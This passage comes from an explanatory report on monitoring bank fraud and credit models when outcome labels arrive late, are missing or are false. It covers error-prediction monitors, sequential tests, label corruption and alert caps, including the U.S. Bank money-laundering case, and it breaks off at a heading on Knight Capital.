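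Suppose a lender has 10,000 old loans, of which 1,000 have large errors. The error model selects 900 loans, and 720 of them have large errors. The other 180, or 1.8% of all loans, are false selections. Later, the error model selects 11% of new loans instead of 9%. Ignoring the margins for chance, the lender subtracts the 1.8% and concludes that at least 9.2% of the new loans have large errors.

The 9.2% is below the original 10%, so a cautious test raises no alarm. But the 10% includes large errors that the error model misses. A more sensitive test compares the 9.2% with the 7.2% of old loans that the error model selected correctly, and raises an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues mainly used the more sensitive test.

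The margins for chance are wide enough to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the lender checks. This guarantee depends on false selections being no more common among new cases than among old ones. In the experiments, this condition held only about half the time, though the excess of false selections was often less than one percentage point. Fraud is so rare in card payments that even an excess of that size could far outnumber the frauds.

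Thieves can evade the monitor without breaking the assumption if they find payments that the main model approves and for which the error model predicts no mistake. The selected share then stays the same and the guarantee against false alarms still holds, but the fraud continues. Someone who wanted to discredit the monitor could instead send harmless payments that look hard to classify, which would break the assumption and set off alarms.

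Amoukou and colleagues created about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets, including one on home-equity credit lines, by leaving certain groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error models explained only about a tenth to a quarter of the variation in errors, so the method doesn't need an accurate one. However, a shift counted as harmful only if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 83% therefore measures how well predicted errors replaced true ones, and it excludes any harm the test would miss even with the true errors.

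Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers used 2014 census data to train an income model for each US state, then applied each model to other states and later years. The method found 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A bank that used it would waste few investigations, but it couldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model was fine.

### PRODEM on Mastercard's data

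In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) apply error prediction to card fraud at Mastercard, where labels take one to six months to arrive. Their system, PRODEM, pairs an ordinary fraud model with a larger neural network. The network can detect more complicated patterns because, unlike the fraud model, it doesn't have to be fast enough to score live payments. The network learns to imitate the fraud model's scores and to predict its errors.

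PRODEM counts a predicted error on a flagged payment as a false positive, and a predicted error on an unflagged payment as a missed fraud. It raises an alarm if estimated false positives, or their ratio to true positives, rise by more than 25% from the baseline. It also raises an alarm if the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, falls by more than 25%.

The researchers used nine months of data from large card issuers. One dataset had over three million transactions a month, and 0.42% of the approved transactions were fraudulent. The other had about five million active accounts a month, of which 0.91% were fraudulent. They trained the fraud model on the first two months and the network that predicts its errors on the third, then tested both on the remaining six. About two-thirds of the errors the network predicted were real, and it found about two-thirds of all errors. The best method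 based on the fraud model's own uncertainty managed roughly half.

| Change from test month 1 to test month 6 | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud value caught, actual | −56% | −32% |
| Share of fraud value caught, PRODEM's estimate | −34% | −51% |
| False positives, actual | +201% | +173% |
| False positives, PRODEM's estimate | +170% | +144% |
| PRODEM's first alarm | Month 4 | Month 4 |
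| First alarm from any other method | Month 5 | Month 5 |

PRODEM got the direction of change right every time and was fairly close on false positives, but it was much less accurate on the fraud caught. If the actual and estimated figures for transactions started at the same level, the estimate was almost 50% too high by the sixth month. For accounts, it was about 28% too low.

The one-month lead over other methods comes from two datasets, with one alarm in each, so it could easily be due to luck or the choice of thresholds. The test also used labels sooner than a bank would have them. With a six-month label delay, a bank wouldn't have complete labels for the third month until the end of the ninth, by which time the test was over, so a live version would have to learn from older errors. The published formula for the share of fraud caught divides by the true value of all fraud, which a bank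 would also have to estimate until the labels arrive. Solozobov adds that monthly results are too coarse for decisions that fraud teams make daily or weekly.

The data record fraud by real criminals, which is a clear advantage over simulated drift. But the researchers trained and tested their fraud model on past data, so the criminals were adapting to whatever controls the issuers had at the time and could not respond to this model or to PRODEM.

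### False alarms from repeated checking

A bank that can estimate performance every day will want to look every day, and this creates a problem even if each estimate is sound. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A bank that tests every working day reaches that figure in about a month. The chance grows more slowly when tests reuse some of the same data, because they aren't independent. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) also found that the false alarm rate greatly exceeds the intended 5% when monitoring is repeated without a correction.

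If the bank knows it will run 20 tests, it can allow each a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the overall chance below 5%. But monitoring usually has no planned end. The bank could instead allow 2.5% for the first month, 1.25% for the second and so on, since these add up to no more than 5%. By the tenth month the allowance would be about 0.005%, and only a very large change would raise an alarm.

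Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence. Imagine someone who starts with £1 and bets that the data have changed. Each new case produces a number p between 0 and 1, and if nothing has changed, every value is equally likely. One simple bet multiplies the bettor's money by

1 − (p − 0.5).

A p of 0.1 turns £1 into £1.40, and a p of 0.9 turns it into £0.60. With no change, the bettor breaks even on average. If small values of p become common, the money grows. Nine values of 0.1 in a row would turn £1 into more than £20.

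In a fair game of this kind (mathematicians call the running total a martingale), the chance of ever reaching c times the starting money is at most 1/c. Otherwise, players could stop when they reached that amount and make a profit on average. So a bank that starts with £1 and raises an alarm at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even if it checks after every payment for ten years. Raising the alarm at £100 instead limits the chance to 1%.

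### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale calculates p by comparing each new error with past errors. Suppose a lender has 999 old loans with known outcomes. When a new loan's outcome becomes known, the model's error on it turns out to be so large that only 49 of the old loans had larger errors. Then p is about 0.05. If the model's errors are getting worse, small values of p will keep appearing and the martingale will grow.

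This test also reacts to harmless changes, such as a larger share of customers who are easy to predict. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting the old cases, much as Białek and colleagues do. In the earlier example, where students became more common, an old student loan would count 2.5 times in the comparison.

WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs and starts the weighting when it passes a set level. The main one uses the model's errors. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. The limit of 1/c on false alarms applies if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. Versions one to four of the paper left out a further technical assumption. The researchers corrected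 this after reviewing the theory with the help of an AI model, and report that the experiments aren't affected.

In tests with simulated changes to data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, WATCH took on average 116, 190 and 173 cases respectively to detect a harmful change, with the limit on false alarms at 1%. An earlier method that tracks the model's error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803.

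These numbers don't carry over easily to payments. The main martingale needs outcome labels, so the count toward 116 cases starts only when labels begin to arrive. Until then, a bank has only the martingale for inputs, which has the same limits as any other input measure. Fraud is also rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and only the frauds have changed, collecting 116 informative cases could take more than 100,000 payments.

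WATCH can also run with a weaker guarantee, which sets a minimum for the average number of cases before a false alarm. The experiments set this minimum at 20,000. At a bank with a million payments a month, that would allow about 50 false alarms a month, so the bank would need a much higher minimum and would detect changes later.

Criminals can evade the test in several ways. If they commit frauds that nobody reports, the resulting labels make the model look right. They could also change their methods slowly. Before the weighting begins, WATCH adds new cases to the old ones it compares against, so a gradual rise in errors could become part of what counts as normal. The 1/c limit would still hold, but it applies only to false alarms and does not guarantee that the bank will notice an attack.

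### Which methods have faced real or adapting fraudsters

| Method | New labels needed? | Test data | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (Kivimäki and colleagues) | No | Synthetic | Simulated |
| Weighted recalibration (Białek and colleagues) | No | US census | Natural, over time |
| Error model (Amoukou and colleagues) | No | Home-equity credit, census, housing and others | Simulated; natural, across states and years |
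| PRODEM (Sethi and colleagues) | Only to train the network | Mastercard transactions and accounts | Natural, over nine months |
| WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | Yes, for the main test | Medical spending, bicycle hire and others | Simulated |

None of these experiments included an opponent who knew about the monitor and tried to evade it. Only PRODEM's data came from live fraud. Amoukou and colleagues used credit data, but the changes in them were artificial. None of the studies ran all five methods on the same financial data, so a bank can't tell from them which would work best on its own portfolio.

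PRODEM's paper compares it with two measures of drift and two of the model's uncertainty, all on the same fraud data. The comparison would be more useful to a bank if it included confidence-based estimation, which needs no second model and takes almost no computation. PRODEM's neural network is worth maintaining only if PRODEM outperforms that method.

### Checking an estimate against a small sample

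A bank can test an estimate of precision without waiting for all the labels. In the example of 1,000 alerts, it could thoroughly investigate 100 chosen at random, including by calling the cardholders. If precision were 80%, about 80 would be fraudulent, give or take eight, so finding only 50 would rule out the estimate. Even a sample of 20 would help, since the chance of finding ten or fewer frauds would be about 0.3% if precision were 80%. The sample must be random because analysts who pick the clearest cases will confirm almost any estimate.

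Recall is harder to check this way. If there were 400 frauds among 998,000 unflagged payments, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The bank would have to sample more heavily where it suspects missed fraud, such as just below the alert threshold or where two models disagree, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

The bank should also save every estimate with its date and compare it with the final figure once the outcomes are known. If estimated precision stayed at 80% for six months while actual precision fell from 79% to 68%, the estimator no longer tracks the model's performance. This comparison comes too late to catch the current month's errors, but managers can use it to decide how much weight to give the next estimate.

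## Outcome labels that are missing, selective or false

A bank can check its early estimates only against outcome labels, which come from records made by customers, investigators, debt collectors and courts rather than from direct observation. These people overlook things and make mistakes, and a few lie. For many cases, nobody records the outcome.

### Where the labels come from

| Case | Who creates the label | Usual delay | Label if nobody acts |
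|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment with an alert | Investigator, often after calling the cardholder | Minutes to several days | None at first, later "genuine" |
| Card payment without an alert | Cardholder, by disputing it | Days to months | "Genuine" |
| Loan | Lender or debt collector, by recording missed payments | One to three years | "Repaid" |
| Declined loan | Nobody | Never | None |
| Possible money laundering | Investigator who decides whether to report it; occasionally a court | Weeks for the investigator, years for the court | "Not suspicious" |

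According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the delay in labeling a card alert depends on how risky the alert looks and how many investigators are free. Solozobov puts the delay for consumer credit at 12 to 36 months, the time a loan takes to mature. A lender that counts only defaults in the first year gets its labels sooner, but they leave out later defaults.

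The last column of the table causes much of the trouble. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which a payment counts as genuine once a set number of days has passed without a dispute. The bank then trains its next model on that label. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a confirmed fraud as reliable but takes a "no fraud" label to mean only that nobody has confirmed fraud.

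In money laundering detection, even a positive label records only a suspicion. A bank that judges its model by the share of alerts that become suspicious activity reports is measuring how often investigators agree with the model, so the share won't fall if both miss a laundering scheme.

### How unreported fraud inflates recall

Suppose thieves attempt 1,000 fraudulent card payments in a month. The model stops 700, and customers report only 100 of the 300 that get through. The bank's records contain 800 frauds, so measured recall is 700/800, or 87.5%, while true recall is 700/1,000, or 70%.

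If true recall is r, customers report a share d of the missed frauds, and the bank records every fraud it stops, then

measured recall = r / (r + (1 − r) · d).

Any change in d therefore changes measured recall. If customers report only 50 of the 300 missed frauds, perhaps because the bank has moved its dispute form, measured recall rises to 93.3% with no change in the model. Measured recall can also rise while the model gets worse. For example, if thieves switch to small charges that few people notice, the model might stop only 600 frauds and customers might report only 60 of the other 400. Measured recall would then be 90.9%, although true recall had fallen to 60%.

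Missing labels would not distort measured recall if they were equally common among caught and missed frauds. If the bank recorded 80% of each, it would have 560 caught frauds and 240 missed ones, and measured recall would equal the true 70%. The 2026 paper on positive-unlabeled learning assumes a constant recording rate like this. Card fraud doesn't fit that assumption well, because an alert makes someone much more likely to investigate the payment and record the fraud.

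### Declined loans and blocked payments

Researchers call outcome labels selective when an earlier decision, such as declining an applicant, determines which cases have a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies that found that testing credit models only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate and fair the models are for all applicants.

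Selective labels can also look like concept drift when the selection process changes. Suppose 100 self-employed applicants have the same inputs in a credit model, and 20 of them would default if given a loan. An underwriter reads their bank statements and turns down 30 of them, including 15 of the 20. The lender makes 70 loans and records five defaults, a rate of 7.1%. The next year it stops reading bank statements, approves 100 similar applicants and records a default rate of 20%. The relation between the model's inputs and defaults seems to have changed, although the applicants are no riskier than before. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes this effect. The lender can check for it by recording how it approved each loan and comparing only loans approved the same way.

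A bank may wrongly count every payment it blocks as fraud. Suppose the model in the earlier example blocks 300 genuine payments along with the 700 frauds. If the bank records all 1,000 as frauds, the model's precision appears to be 100% instead of 70%, and its recall appears to be 90.9% (1,000/1,100). Some blocked customers will complain, which gives the bank a correct label, but others will just pay with another bank's card, and the false label will remain.

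A model can keep making the same mistake if its own selections determine which labels it gets. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines this problem in insurance, where a company observes fraud only in the claims it investigates. If a model wrongly gives low fraud scores to staged windscreen damage, the insurer won't investigate those claims, and the model will never get the labels that could correct it, no matter how many similar claims come in.

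### Quick labels from alerts and later labels from customers

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how much the source of a label matters, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that the labels for all other payments arrived after seven days. They trained models on the investigators' labels, on the later labels, and on both.

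A model trained only on the investigators' labels raised more precise alerts than one trained only on the later labels or on both kinds pooled. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. This makes sense, since it had learned to tell frauds from other suspicious payments and had seen few ordinary ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend training a separate model on each kind of label and averaging the two models' scores, which also gave more precise alerts than pooling the labels.

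Precision among reviewed alerts can therefore look good even when the model ranks the remaining payments badly. A monitoring team needs the later labels to detect the problem.

A common statistical remedy gives more weight to labelled payments that were less likely to be selected. It failed on the investigators' labels because the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, and so got the least weight. It worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500, where selection depended on a recorded amount and not on whether the payment looked fraudulent.

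Even accurate quick labels can be misleading when the amount of fraud changes. If investigators check 100 cards in a day and find that 40 are fraudulent, precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the best possible precision was 50%, so the model achieved 80% of the maximum. The bank can calculate the 40% immediately, but it has to wait for customers' reports to calculate the 80%. In the study, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards in that dataset.

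The experiment's conditions were still easier than those in real operation. Its longest delay was 15 days, whereas some disputes take months. It also treated undisputed payments as genuine, so unreported fraud distorts its performance measures too.

### Decisions that change the outcome

A lender's response to a correct prediction can make it look wrong. Suppose a credit model estimates a 30% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers, and 30 of them would default if the lender did nothing. The lender phones all 100 and offers lower monthly payments, and only 18 default. In the monitoring report, the model then appears to overestimate risk by 12 percentage points. If the lender recalibrates the model to predict 18%, similar borrowers may no longer qualify for a call, in which case 30 of the next 100 would default.

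Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, studied this problem with simulated hospital patients. Their model predicted which patients would need readmission within 30 days, and doctors used its predictions to decide who should get a follow-up appointment. If doctors tend to treat high-risk patients, fewer of them are readmitted. The model's high-risk predictions then look less accurate than they are, and its low-risk predictions look more accurate.

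One correction is to randomise some decisions and weight the results. If the lender phones a random 90% of high-risk borrowers, it can count each borrower it did not phone ten times to estimate what would happen without calls. It cannot do this if it phones everyone. A strict lending cut-off creates the same problem, because no applicant beyond it receives a loan.

Feng and colleagues compared six corrected monitors with a naive one in 12 simulated settings, each with a sudden change in patients' risk. The naive monitor detected the change fastest when it affected every patient, but only because doctors' responses had already lowered the monitor's measure of accuracy before the change. In other settings it was one of the slowest.

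Randomising decisions sped up detection when the change affected patients who got a follow-up, because it gave more patients follow-ups, but slowed detection when the change affected patients who didn't get one. The most powerful of the corrected monitors checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It worked about as well without randomisation, provided the data recorded everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. A lender would struggle to meet this condition if its staff relied on unrecorded impressions from phone calls.

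### Disputed purchases and misfiled losses

Some customers dispute purchases they made themselves. They may not recognise the merchant's name on the statement, or may want to keep both the goods and the money. The fraud model usually gives such a payment a low score, because it came from the real customer on their usual phone. If the bank accepts the dispute, it records the payment as a fraud that the model missed.

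In the example with 1,000 frauds, adding 100 false disputes lowers measured recall from 87.5% to 700/900, or 77.8%. Adding 200 lowers it to 70%, which matches true recall only because the 200 false frauds offset 200 unreported real ones. If the bank then gets better at rejecting false disputes, measured recall will rise back to 87.5%, and the fraud team may get credit even though detection has not improved.

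To look for false disputes, an analyst can compare a disputed payment with the customer's earlier purchases. If the order was delivered to the customer's home and came from a merchant they had used five times without complaint, the analyst has reason to check the dispute further. The dispute could still be genuine, since a relative may have used the card without permission.

Banks can also mislabel fraud, for example by writing off an invented borrower's debt as an ordinary default. Suppose a bank stops 80 fraudulent card applications and later identifies 20 that it missed, so its recall appears to be 80%. If another 50 are recorded as credit losses, true recall is 80/150, or 53%. Those 50 accounts might raise defaults from an expected 950 to 1,000, an increase small enough to look like chance, so neither the fraud team nor the credit team has much reason to investigate.

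Lenders can review defaulted accounts on which the borrower never made a payment, especially if several share a phone number or address. Debt collectors can delay a default label by accepting a token payment and resetting the count of missed payments, so a lender should keep the original payment history and recalculate defaults from it.

### The experiment with flipped fraud labels

Some researchers corrupt labels on purpose to measure the damage. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, using one million insurance claims and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that flipping 5% of the labels in that study cut the insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%.

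It is unclear what the 47% measures. Kure and colleagues describe corrupting the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and they never say that they tested the model on clean labels. The fall in recall could therefore come from a worse model, wrong labels in the test set, or both. They also say in one place that they flipped 5% of fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels.

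That difference greatly affects measured recall. The clean model's results imply that about 2% of the claims were fraudulent, or 20,000 out of a million. Suppose a model catches 88% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of genuine claims, and only the test labels change. Flipping 5% of all the labels at random would label 49,000 genuine claims as fraud and 1,000 frauds as genuine. The model would flag about 17,000 of the 68,000 claims now labelled as fraud, so its measured recall would fall to 25%. Flipping 5% of only the fraud labels would leave measured recall at 88%. Wrong test labels alone could therefore produce a bigger fall than the published one, or no fall.

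Random label errors may damage a retrained model less than the headline suggests. If 5% of all labels are flipped at random, a claim whose true chance of fraud is p gets a fraud label with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. That probability is above 50% exactly when p is above 50%, so an ideal model that flags claims above 50% would make the same decisions as before. A real random forest can still learn some of the errors.

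The published results are also inconsistent. The paper reports 47% recall, 2.8% of genuine claims wrongly flagged and 74.5% accuracy, which is possible only if about 45% of the claims were fraudulent. Precision would then be about 93%, but the paper reports 38%. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how large the damage is.

A better experiment would train and test the model with both clean and corrupted labels.

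| | Clean test labels | Corrupted test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training labels | Normal performance | Damage to the measurement |
| Corrupted training labels | Damage to the model | Both kinds of damage |

A bank can do the same if it keeps a set of carefully verified cases that it never uses for training and that few people can edit.

Corrupting selected labels could do more harm than flipping labels at random. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on price forecasts in which Gallagher and colleagues swapped the buy and sell labels on the least profitable 10% of examples, and losses rose by more than 130%.

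Outsiders would find this hard to do to a card-fraud model. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that fraudsters generally can't reach the training data, and that even a large group would struggle to add enough payments to influence it. An employee with access to the labels could do it more easily, particularly if the aim is only to make reported results look better. In a month with a million payments, relabelling 50 of the 100 reported frauds in the earlier example as customer error would change only one label in 20,000 but raise measured recall from 87.5% to 93.3%.

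### When false declines move between customers

A bank that looks only at totals can miss a problem even when its labels are correct. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud model that began to treat one group of customers unfairly after retraining. The group represented customers with a legally protected characteristic. It made 30% of the payments and was no more likely to commit fraud than other customers. The simulation had 500 batches of 1,000 payments, about 4% of them fraudulent.

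A missed fraud cost 1 unit and a false decline cost 0.1, so the model declined any payment with a predicted fraud risk above 9.1%. After batch 300, the retrained model gave the group higher scores. The simulated bank also adjusted the model to decline the same share of all payments as before, as a real bank might after retraining.

| Measure | Before | After | First alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments declined, affected group | 11.2% | 25.4% | Not monitored |
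| Genuine payments declined, other customers | 11.2% | 5.3% | Not monitored |
| All payments declined | 12.4% | 12.4% | None |
| Fraud loss per payment | 0.0227 | 0.0238 | None |
| Total cost of errors per payment | 0.0334 | 0.0346 | None |
| Ratio of error cost to surprise | 0.769 | 0.745 | After 13 batches |

Across all customers, false declines rose only from 11.2% to about 11.3% of genuine payments. The total cost of errors never triggered an alarm in the 200 batches after the change.

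The ratio in the last row did better because it reflects how confident the model was in its mistakes. It divides the cost of the errors by the "surprise", the gap between the predicted and actual cost of declining each wrongly judged payment. The ratio is 0.91 if the model declines a genuine payment with a predicted fraud risk of 10%, just over the threshold, and 0.18 if the predicted risk is 50%. After retraining, the model declined many genuine payments from the group with unjustified confidence, and the group's ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.58.

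Aldridge and Krawciw also tested stricter alarm levels and a weaker unfair effect. With the alarm level used above, the average delay was 18 batches and false alarms stayed below 0.5%. A stricter level roughly doubled the delay to 35 batches, and an even stricter one missed a fifth of the changes. When the unfair effect was a third weaker, the original level detected it 83% of the time.

The data were entirely artificial and included a label showing whether each declined payment was genuine. A real bank often doesn't have that label, and without it the monitor can't calculate the cost of a false decline. Even when the labels exist, they may take weeks to arrive.

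If the bank already tracks the affected group, checking that group's decline rate would be much simpler and faster than using the ratio, because a bank knows its decline rates immediately. At least 24% of the group's payments must have been declined after the change, about twice the overall rate. With about 300 of the group's payments in each batch, one batch would probably be enough to notice the difference. The ratio is more useful when nobody knows which group to check.

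### Random approvals and reviews

The most direct way to learn about declined applicants is to approve a few at random. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of £5,000 to people it would normally decline. If 25 default and the lender loses £3,000 on each, the defaults cost £75,000. If the other 75 pay £600 each in interest, the net cost is £30,000. The lender can reduce this cost by making smaller loans. It should exclude anyone who clearly can't afford to repay from the test, but it will then learn nothing about those applicants.

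Lenders can also try to infer the missing labels. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that adding inferred labels for rejected applicants to the training data brought only modest gains. Correcting the model's evaluation was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to set acceptance rates raised profit by about 8%. These methods cost less than random approvals, but they replace missing outcomes with assumptions.

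A bank can ask a customer to confirm a suspicious purchase in its app before declining it, which often produces a label within minutes. The label may be false if a thief controls the customer's phone or has persuaded the customer to approve the payment.

Random reviews of payments without alerts take time away from riskier cases. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. A bank could mix the random cases into the normal queue without marking them, but it would still miss some fraud. If a team that checks 100 cards a day replaces its five lowest-ranked alerts with random cases, and a fifth of those alerts are fraudulent, it will miss about one fraudulent card a day.

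### Mature labels, second reviews and results by group

Waiting for labels to mature requires no extra investigation, but it keeps a faulty model in use for longer. In the meantime, a bank can compare months at the same age. If January's payments had 60 disputes after 30 days and February's had 90, the comparison is fair even though neither month's labels are complete. It is less reliable if the bank has changed its dispute process, because customers may be reporting the same amount of fraud sooner. The bank should save the labels as they stood on each reporting date, so that it can tell a late label from one that someone has changed.

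A second analyst should review a random sample of cases without seeing the first verdict or the model's score. The sample should include cases from each source of labels, such as accepted disputes, rejected disputes and credit losses. If ten of 200 sampled credit losses turn out to be fraud, about 5% of all credit losses are probably mislabeled, though the true share could easily be between 3% and 9%. Two analysts who read the same incomplete file can make the same mistake, so some reviews should include new evidence, such as information from a call to the customer.

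Reporting results by group takes little extra work if the bank already has the data. But banks often don't record characteristics such as ethnicity, and a substitute such as postcode will put some people in the wrong group. Small groups also produce noisy results. A bank can start with decline rates, which need no outcome labels, and save the more expensive random approvals and reviews for groups whose rates have changed without an obvious reason.

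## Alert thresholds, alert volumes and the response to alerts

An alert threshold affects which crimes a bank finds and which outcome labels it collects. Managers often set the threshold partly based on how many cases their staff can review. A bank that does this can report steady alert numbers and high precision while it misses more crime every year.

### How a threshold divides the work

Some firms use two thresholds. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a card-fraud system that automatically approves payments with very low risk scores and declines those with very high ones. Analysts review the payments in between, which were those scoring from 500 to 617 for the client in that study.

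With a single threshold, the bank can miss less fraud only by doing more review work. The table below extends the earlier example of a million card payments in a month, 1,000 of them fraudulent, assuming each review takes six minutes.

| Threshold | Alerts | Frauds caught | Precision | Recall | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 40% | 50 hours |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 60% | 200 hours |
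| 0.60 | 6,000 | 750 | 12.5% | 75% | 600 hours |

Precision falls at each step, but it is an average over all alerts, and the bank needs to know how many of the extra alerts are fraudulent. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 adds 1,500 alerts and catches 200 more frauds, so about 13% of the extra alerts are fraudulent. Lowering it again to 0.60 adds 4,000 alerts and catches 150 more frauds, or just under 4%. If a review costs £4 and catching a fraud saves £200, an extra alert is worth reviewing if it has more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. On those figures, the bank should choose 0.60, even though its precision is by far the lowest.

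### Steady alerts while fraud doubles

Suppose the bank chooses 0.95 instead. The next year, fraud doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 cases a month, and the system still raises 500 alerts, 400 of them correct. Precision stays at 80%. Recall falls from 40% to 20%, and missed frauds rise from 600 to 1,600. If the monthly report contains only alert counts, precision and review times, nothing in it will change.

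This could happen because thieves have found a method that scores low, or because the bank has capped the number of alerts. If the additional frauds scored like the old ones and there were no cap, the system would raise about 900 alerts, 800 of them correct. With a cap of 500, analysts would see only the highest-scoring of those 900, and the reported precision would probably rise to 89% or more even though fraud had doubled.

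Low precision is also weak evidence, because it depends on how common the crime is. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts in money-laundering and trade surveillance are false positives. One model in the paper flagged 60% of suspicious accounts and 15% of innocent ones. Its precision was 50%, but a fifth of the accounts in the synthetic test data were suspicious. The same model's precision would fall to about 4% if 1% of accounts were suspicious, and to about 0.4% if 0.1% were. Cybersecurity teams have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

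A rise in alerts is also hard to interpret. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. In its first month of live use, with three analysts, the system raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month from the bank's existing rules. The researchers attribute the increase to broader coverage. They may be right, but the number of alerts can't show how many mules the system missed.

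A fall in analysts' workload can also be misleading, because a system that dismissed every alert would leave them with no alerts to review but would miss every attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that screen security alerts, therefore recommends reading the share of alerts sent to analysts together with the miss rate.

### U.S. Bank's alert limits

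U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, based the number of money-laundering alerts it investigated on how many staff it had. In February 2018 its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $528 million and accepted a statement of facts as accurate in return for a deferred prosecution. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the agreement in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*.

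From 2004 the bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace. Its main tool scored account activity each month, added up the scores for each customer or account, and raised alerts on the highest totals. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts rather than one for every customer above a given level of risk. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Complaint* (2018) gives the monthly limit as 1,500 in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown over that period.

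The bank also ran 22 separate rules and capped the six that produced the most alerts. Another setting stopped the rules from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a review of just three rules that found this setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013.

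The limits saved the bank money. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and about 30 people investigating money laundering. By 2007, one employee had noted that staffing alone increasingly determined how many rule alerts the team worked on, and had called this a risk.

The bank had good evidence that the limits were too tight. From 2007 it carried out below-threshold testing on cases that fell just under them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, these tests regularly showed that the bank should have filed suspicious activity reports on more than 25% of the tested transactions, and on as many as 80%. FinCEN puts the average at 50% for the year to November 2011. Cases just below a well-placed threshold should seldom need a report, but about half of those just below the bank's threshold for review needed one.

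Compliance staff asked for lower thresholds and more investigators. In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing instead, for reasons that the Treasury calls a pretext. The OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, so bank officials hid the practice. An employee kept references to limited resources out of the minutes of a meeting. In 2013 the executive who oversaw the programme removed all mention of alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. An independent validation might have exposed the caps, but the SearchSpace manager wrote the validation reports, and a colleague only read and signed them.

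After the OCC took action in 2015, the bank reviewed old transactions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. These results came from several reviews of different six-month periods, although the U.S. Attorney's Office describes them as coming from just six months. According to FinCEN, suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the reports. Another 431 concerned transfers through an outside money-transfer company, which the bank hadn't monitored when the sender was not a customer, and the remaining 162 concerned high-risk customers and cash services. None of the reviews covered the whole period of a fault, so the total number of missed reports is unknown and probably much larger.

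About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the below-threshold tests. The tests sampled only cases right beside the limits, while the later reviews also covered many other cases, which probably explains most of the difference. The 9% yield is still higher than the under 5% that industry estimates imply for ordinary alerts.

Before all this came out, the bank's figures could easily have looked orderly, and they would not have got worse if money laundering had doubled. The cap kept the number of alerts steady and in line with the size of the team. The tool selected the highest-scoring alerts, so those that remained were likely to be worth investigating.

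A count of exactly 500 alerts every month almost certainly means that someone has capped the number. If customers' behaviour determined the count, and the average was 500, it would typically vary by 20 or more from month to month. A reviewer can also record the lowest score that produced an alert each month. With a fixed threshold, that score hardly moves, but under a cap it rises when suspicious activity increases, because higher-scoring customers displace lower-scoring ones.

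FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. His subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

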